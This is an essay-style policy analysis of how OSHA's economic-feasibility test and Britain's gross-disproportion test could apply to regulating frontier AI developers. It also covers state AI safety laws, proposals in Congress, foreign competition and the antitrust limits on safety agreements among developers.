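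The figures also go out of date quickly, and an OSHA standard usually takes years to write. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A standard costing the two companies a combined $1 billion a year would have taken 3.3% of their annualised revenue in January and less than 1% in August.

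Outsiders may not know even the current figures. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion in October. Anthropic and OpenAI also use different accounting methods. Anthropic's revenue includes what its cloud partners sell, whereas for some sales of this kind OpenAI records just its own portion. A regulator could require comparable accounts, which would be easier than getting cotton mills to reveal how many machines they had.

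The best defence of the American test is that its profit screen is only a rule of thumb, and a company that can raise billions from investors may survive for years without a profit. A regulator could drop the profit threshold and ask whether developers could still raise enough money with the safeguard in place. This would serve the test's purpose better, but the strictness of a safety rule would then depend on the stock market, and a sharp fall in share prices could make a feasible standard infeasible within a month.

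Losses would not excuse a developer in Britain, because ONR disregards ability to pay. But they could make the cost of a safeguard harder to measure. If a reactor shuts down for repairs, its owner can calculate the lost profit from its usual sales of electricity. If an unprofitable developer delays a model by three months, it may save money at first, because it doesn't have to pay for the computing power to serve the new model's users. But it also loses some of its chance of leading the industry later, and an inspector would find that loss much harder to check.

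### A harm larger than the industry

The hypothetical accident would do $300 billion of harm. That is almost four times the four developers' combined yearly revenue, but less than the $1.76 trillion they would be worth together at $440 billion each. A worse accident could easily exceed their combined value, since one that killed ten million people would do $30 trillion of harm.

Suppose a third safeguard, C, would cut each developer's yearly chance of causing this larger accident by one in 200. It would cost each developer $15 billion a year, three-quarters of its revenue, and customers would not pay nearly enough to cover it. The benefit would be $150 billion a year per developer, ten times the cost. C is infeasible under the American test because it would close the industry. The British test and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would each require a regulator to impose it, even if no developer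 could stay in business.

A limit based on the industry's survival seems wrong here, because the public would bear a loss many times larger than the industry's value. Such a limit was easier to defend for cotton dust, because the people at risk also depended on the industry for their wages.

The industry could not compensate them either. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where a severe accident could also do more harm than the industry could pay for. A 1957 American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can get, but they point out that this does not limit the harm. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus of liabilities that insurance may not cover.

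The best defense of the American test is that it limits the agency and not Congress. If the only adequate safeguard would close an industry, elected legislators can still close it, and it is reasonable to deny agency officials the power to do so by setting a standard. Until Congress acts, the agency must still require the strictest safeguard the industry can bear. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it is less reassuring if an accident could happen before Congress acts.

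The British result is also open to a good objection. C's cost to the developers leaves out what others would lose if the industry closed. Patients might lose new medicines, and businesses might lose tools they depend on. An inspector who followed ONR's rule on outside sacrifices would ignore these losses, but if they came to more than $135 billion a year for each developer, C would do more harm than good.

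*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much risk of human extinction a government concerned only with public welfare should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. In its main scenario, with a single risk at the moment AI takes over, the acceptable risk is less than 0.28%. The result depends on assumptions about growth, attitudes to risk and the value of future consumption, but it suggests that even an enormous economic benefit would justify only a small chance of extinction. The calculation does not depend on whether AI companies are profitable.

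The British test has a different weakness, because it requires someone to judge how likely the accident is. C is worth $150 billion a year if it lowers the chance by one in 200, but only $15 million if it lowers it by one in two million. Nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to know which figure is closer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks.

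*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that most developers rely on capability thresholds instead of stating a probability. Those that compare the risk with a baseline use different baselines. The review of developers' safety frameworks recommended that companies state the maximum risk they would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. A regulator could then at least dispute the stated limit.

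*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also describes an existing technique called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This would be a poor guide for AI developers, because a company worth $440 billion can lose no more than that, so the measure would leave out the other $29.56 trillion of harm from the larger accident.

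Even a tiny probability of extreme harm can dominate the British calculation. If an accident could kall all eight billion people, cutting its yearly probability by one in a million would be worth $24 billion at $3 million per death. Safeguard A, which looked far too expensive at $100 million, would then cost much less than its benefit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the British test to frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and note that the severity of an existential risk can look infinite in a risk assessment. If an inspector accepted that, no safeguard could be grossly disproportionate, and the developer might have to stop altogether.

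British regulators have some protection against this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects firms to assess only reasonably foreseeable risks, so a developer would not have to spend billions guarding against every imaginable disaster. An inspector could also skip the calculation and require the developer to justify omitting each further safeguard. Because the developer would bear the burden of proof, uncertainty about the probability of a disaster would not automatically excuse it from adding a safeguard.

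Feakins and colleagues want developers to make this kind of argument in a safety case, a structured explanation of why a system is acceptably safe, supported by evidence. They criticise existing proposals for relying too much on tests of a finished model. An aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the chance of failure at every stage of its design, not just because it passed its tests. Similarly, a developer could show how it reduced known dangers during training, even if it could not calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

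This makes the British test usable without an exact probability, but it doesn't establish when an inspector should stop asking for more precautions. An inspector can compare the cost of a chlorine valve with records of past leaks. For C, two careful inspectors could disagree about the benefit by a factor of 10,000, so that one would close the industry and the other would do nothing.

The American test requires less information about probability, because the regulator does not have to show that each further safeguard is worth its cost. But the regulator must still show that the risk is significant and that the safeguard would substantially reduce it. OSHA could measure the lead in a smelter's air before and after the owner installed a ventilation hood. An AI regulator could count the dangerous requests a filter blocks, but would have to infer how much that lowers the chance of an accident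 that has never happened.

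## Whom a common rule can bind, and how soon

A common rule helps a careful developer only once it is in force, and only against the rivals it covers. OSHA usually takes years to write a standard, and its standards do not apply outside the United States.

### Seven years and nine months

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue each one, including 39 months after it had published a proposal. Sixteen took more than ten years, including the chromium standard. The fastest, the rule on 428 substances that the Eleventh Circuit struck down, took 15 months.

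The average probably understates how long OSHA takes, because it leaves out work that was still unfinished. In 2012 OSHA had been working on silica since 1997 and on beryllium, a toxic metal, since 2000. It issued the silica standard in 2016 and the beryllium standard in 2017. In Safety+Health's *Unmaking a rule*, Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, calls seven years a conservative estimate for a major standard.

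A standard on heat has taken far longer. NIOSH first recommended one in 1972, and OSHA proposed one in August 2024. OSHA stopped taking comments in October 2025 and had taken no further action by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Regulation of Employee Exposure to Heat*. OSHA now plans a supplementary proposal in December 2026 and final action in October 2027, as reported in AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026).

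The feasibility test causes part of the delay. OSHA has to study every industry where a hazard occurs and estimate what the controls would cost in each. Its staff usually need an employer's permission to visit a site for this research. The alternative is to survey the industry, but designing a survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. Consulting small businesses, which the law requires for some standards, adds about eight months. OSHA must also show that the risk is significant, and judges review its evidence more strictly than they review most agencies'.

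Politics causes delay too. The head of OSHA typically serves for about three years, and a new one often has different priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 of its standards staff on an ergonomics rule, instead of the usual five, and neglected other standards. Congress cancelled the rule after OSHA finished it in 2000.

If OSHA had begun a standard in March 2019 and taken the average time, the standard would appear in December 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, in February 2019. Deadlines set by Congress or a court help, but not enough. The nine standards that had them still took about 55 months on average, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

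An AI regulator might well be quicker than OSHA. It would oversee one industry and a handful of large companies, so it would be more like the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). MSHA inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, and agency officials told GAO that these visits keep their knowledge current. Courts also review MSHA's rules more leniently than OSHA's. An AI regulator with inspectors inside the main developers could skip much of the research that slows OSHA down, although it would have to keep up with a technology that changes faster than mining.

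### Emergency standards

OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA then has six months to replace it with a permanent standard. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down all or part of five of them.

The last of the nine emergency standards was for asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court thought the projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger within six months, and said that OSHA could achieve much of the benefit by enforcing the existing limit. OSHA could not prove an emergency even though doctors had documented asbestos victims for decades, so an agency would struggle to prove one for an AI accident that has never happened.

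In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a later emergency standard that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested for it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the justices thought OSHA had probably exceeded its powers, which cover workplace safety and not "broad public health measures". A standard to protect the general public from AI models would meet the same objection, so Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could write one.

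### What the general duty clause can do meanwhile

British employers owe their duty as soon as a hazard appears, even if no rule covers it. The nearest American equivalent is the general duty clause, which OSHA can enforce where it has no standard. OSHA used the clause against Walmart after a crowd of shoppers crushed a worker to death in 2008, and now uses it for heat hazards. In 2021 it fined a sugar cane harvesting company the maximum of $136,532 for exposing workers to excessive heat, then settled for $81,919.20.

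Under the clause, OSHA can use one firm's precautions as evidence against another. Its *Field Operations Manual* says inspectors can show that a hazard is preventable by pointing to other companies that have prevented it, and that an industry recognises a hazard by pointing to the steps its members have taken. According to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, an employer that lags well behind its industry cannot use lack of money as a defence. McGowan took the same view in the asbestos case.

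But the clause is much narrower than the British duty. It protects only the cited employer's own employees, so it would do nothing for an AI company's customers or for strangers. OSHA generally cannot rely on another industry's knowledge of a hazard, whereas British nuclear firms must look for good practice in other dangerous industries. The cited employer can also choose any effective remedy, so a citation does not commit competitors to the same expense.

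Enforcement is also slow, because OSHA has to prove every element against one employer at a time. The agency found that using the general duty clause takes so many staff that it is not always practical, especially for an emerging hazard. The clause may also become narrower, because OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposes to limit its use for inherently risky professional activities.

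### Rivals outside the country

The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employers in the United States and its territories. This makes sense for cotton dust, which harms people at the mill, even though foreign mills can then sell their cloth more cheaply. But an AI model can do harm anywhere, and a developer in another country can serve American customers over the internet.

The most important foreign competitors are Chinese. Their best models trail the strongest public American ones by some months. Many are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December 2026, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

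A lead of some months leaves room for a moderately burdensome American rule. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would not give China the lead if it happened once, but it might if it were repeated for every generation of models, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might slow somewhat, because some of them train their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an American official who calls this the main reason the gap has narrowed, but people familiar with the Chinese companies call it one of several factors.

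Foreign developers sometimes take safety precautions too. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company accepted a weaker product for the sake of safety, although the model still scored far higher than the previous version, which scored 33%.

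### A rule about what is sold

Congress could avoid much of the problem by regulating the models that companies sell or use in the United States, wherever those models were developed. Under American law, importers already cannot sell new cars that fail federal safety standards. Similarly, OSHA requires chemical importers to classify the hazards of what they bring in, even if none of their own workers touch it.

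The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) mentions these duties as an example of a law that raises safety practices across the industry.

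The invented developers from the last section show how much such a rule could help. When all four adopted safeguard B and raised their prices by 10%, each made a profit of $0.9 billion. Suppose that 40% of their revenue comes from abroad, where rivals without B stop them from raising prices. If the rule covers every model sold in the United States, each developer takes in $12.54 billion at home and $8 billion abroad, leaving a profit of about $0.5 billion after costs of $20 billion. If the rule covers only models built in the United States, foreign rivals can undercut the four at home as well, leaving them with zero profit at best.

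Open-weight models are harder to control. A regulator can forbid cloud companies to host a model that lacks B, and most banks and hospitals will not knowingly use an illegal one. This protects the American developers' sales, but a criminal can still download the model and run it privately, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max, keeps the model on computers it controls, so it can add a safeguard later.

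A rule about sales can therefore relieve most of the commercial pressure and still leave much of the risk from misuse. Even if a developer could no longer argue that it would lose American customers by adding the safeguard, it could argue that an attacker would use another AI system.

### The state laws

Several American states have acted faster than OSHA usually does. Four have their own standards for both indoor and outdoor heat, and three have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, about nine months after its introduction, and has been in force since January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

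SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

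New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state required when Illinois passed the law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

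None of the three laws has a test of economic feasibility or gross disproportion. They hardly need one, because they do not specify how strong a developer's safeguards must be. The nearest thing to a cost limit is the revenue threshold, which exempts small companies from the main duties whether or not they could afford them. As a result, a start-up or foreign laboratory with a very dangerous model might not need a framework.

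California's threshold for computing operations may miss some important models too. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the state counts operations as he does, its rules on releasing a new frontier model would not apply to those models. Anthropic would still need a framework if it had ever trained a model above the threshold.

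The laws also do little about competitor clauses. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer writes the framework and can include such a clause. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law penalizes broken promises but doesn't set the minimum standard that a careful developer needs its rivals to meet.

New York came closer to setting one. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That test was more like the British duty than OSHA's test, because it concerned one company's conduct and did not mention the industry's finances. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

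### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could set one minimum for the whole country. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

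That test is hard to meet. It resembles the "grave danger" that OSHA failed to prove for asbestos, and it puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a British employer has to justify leaving out a precaution. Under it, a developer could probably release a model whose dangers were serious but uncertain, and its rivals would have to decide whether to do the same.

Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Federal OSHA standards generally do that too, but a state can run its own programme if it is at least as effective as OSHA's. A federal AI law without such an exception could leave people in Illinois with less protection than they have now. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

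Competition is also an obstacle here. President Trump said in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). His condition is much like a competitor clause for a whole country, and it would be just as hard to apply.

### Can Congress leave the details to an agency?

Congress could hardly write technical rules for AI and keep them up to date itself, so it would probably ask an agency to do it. Opponents might then argue that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to make laws. Allstates Refractory Contractors, which OSHA had fined $10,000 over an injury on a catwalk, made this argument against OSHA's power to set any standard that is "reasonably necessary or appropriate". In *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023), summarised by Justia, the Sixth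 Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge, as other appeals courts had done. The judges reasoned that the Act's stated purposes and principles limit OSHA's choices enough.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su*, in July 2024. Thomas (2024) dissented, and Gorsuch would also have heard the appeal. Thomas suggested that the Act might be the broadest grant of power to any federal agency, covering matters from the design of lawnmowers to trainers' contact with whales. He compared it to letting the tax authority impose any tax it thinks "appropriate", and said at least five justices had shown interest in a stricter test.

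The Supreme Court has not adopted the stricter test. In 2025 six justices applied the old one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* and upheld a programme of telephone subsidies. An AI law would be safer if it gave the agency more guidance than the word "appropriate" does. Section 6(b)(5) gives more, although Rehnquist thought even "feasible" was too vague. Congress could address his objection by stating how much financial damage to the industry it is willing to accept. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which gives Congress another reason to define its terms.

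### An agreement among developers

The developers could try to agree on common safeguards without a law. They already cooperate a little. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed that year to share some safety information. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests they go further, for example by telling one another about accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety tests, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

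American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. Felstead is mainly concerned with agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide up the market, and with exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Federal guidelines described how competitors could collaborate lawfully until the two agencies responsible withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation that year. Felstead thinks fear of a lawsuit may deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow.

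A good motive may not make an agreement between competitors lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Stevens, who later wrote the benzene opinion, rejected the defence for the Supreme Court. He reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

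The four invented developers could probably publish a shared technical standard for safeguard B, because a court would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. They could not agree to raise their prices by 10% to pay for it. Each would have to raise prices on its own and hope the others did the same. An agreement to hold back new models for 90 days would be even riskier because it would directly restrict what they sell.

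Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, and Felstead suggests borrowing from existing laws on joint research and information sharing. An exemption would make a pause lawful but would not require anyone to join or stay. The developer that most needed restraining could refuse to sign, and a signatory that fell behind could leave. OpenAI's proposed shared limits would have the same problem unless a government enforced them. The companies can safely ask for enforcement together, because antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby jointly for a law, even one that would restrict them all.
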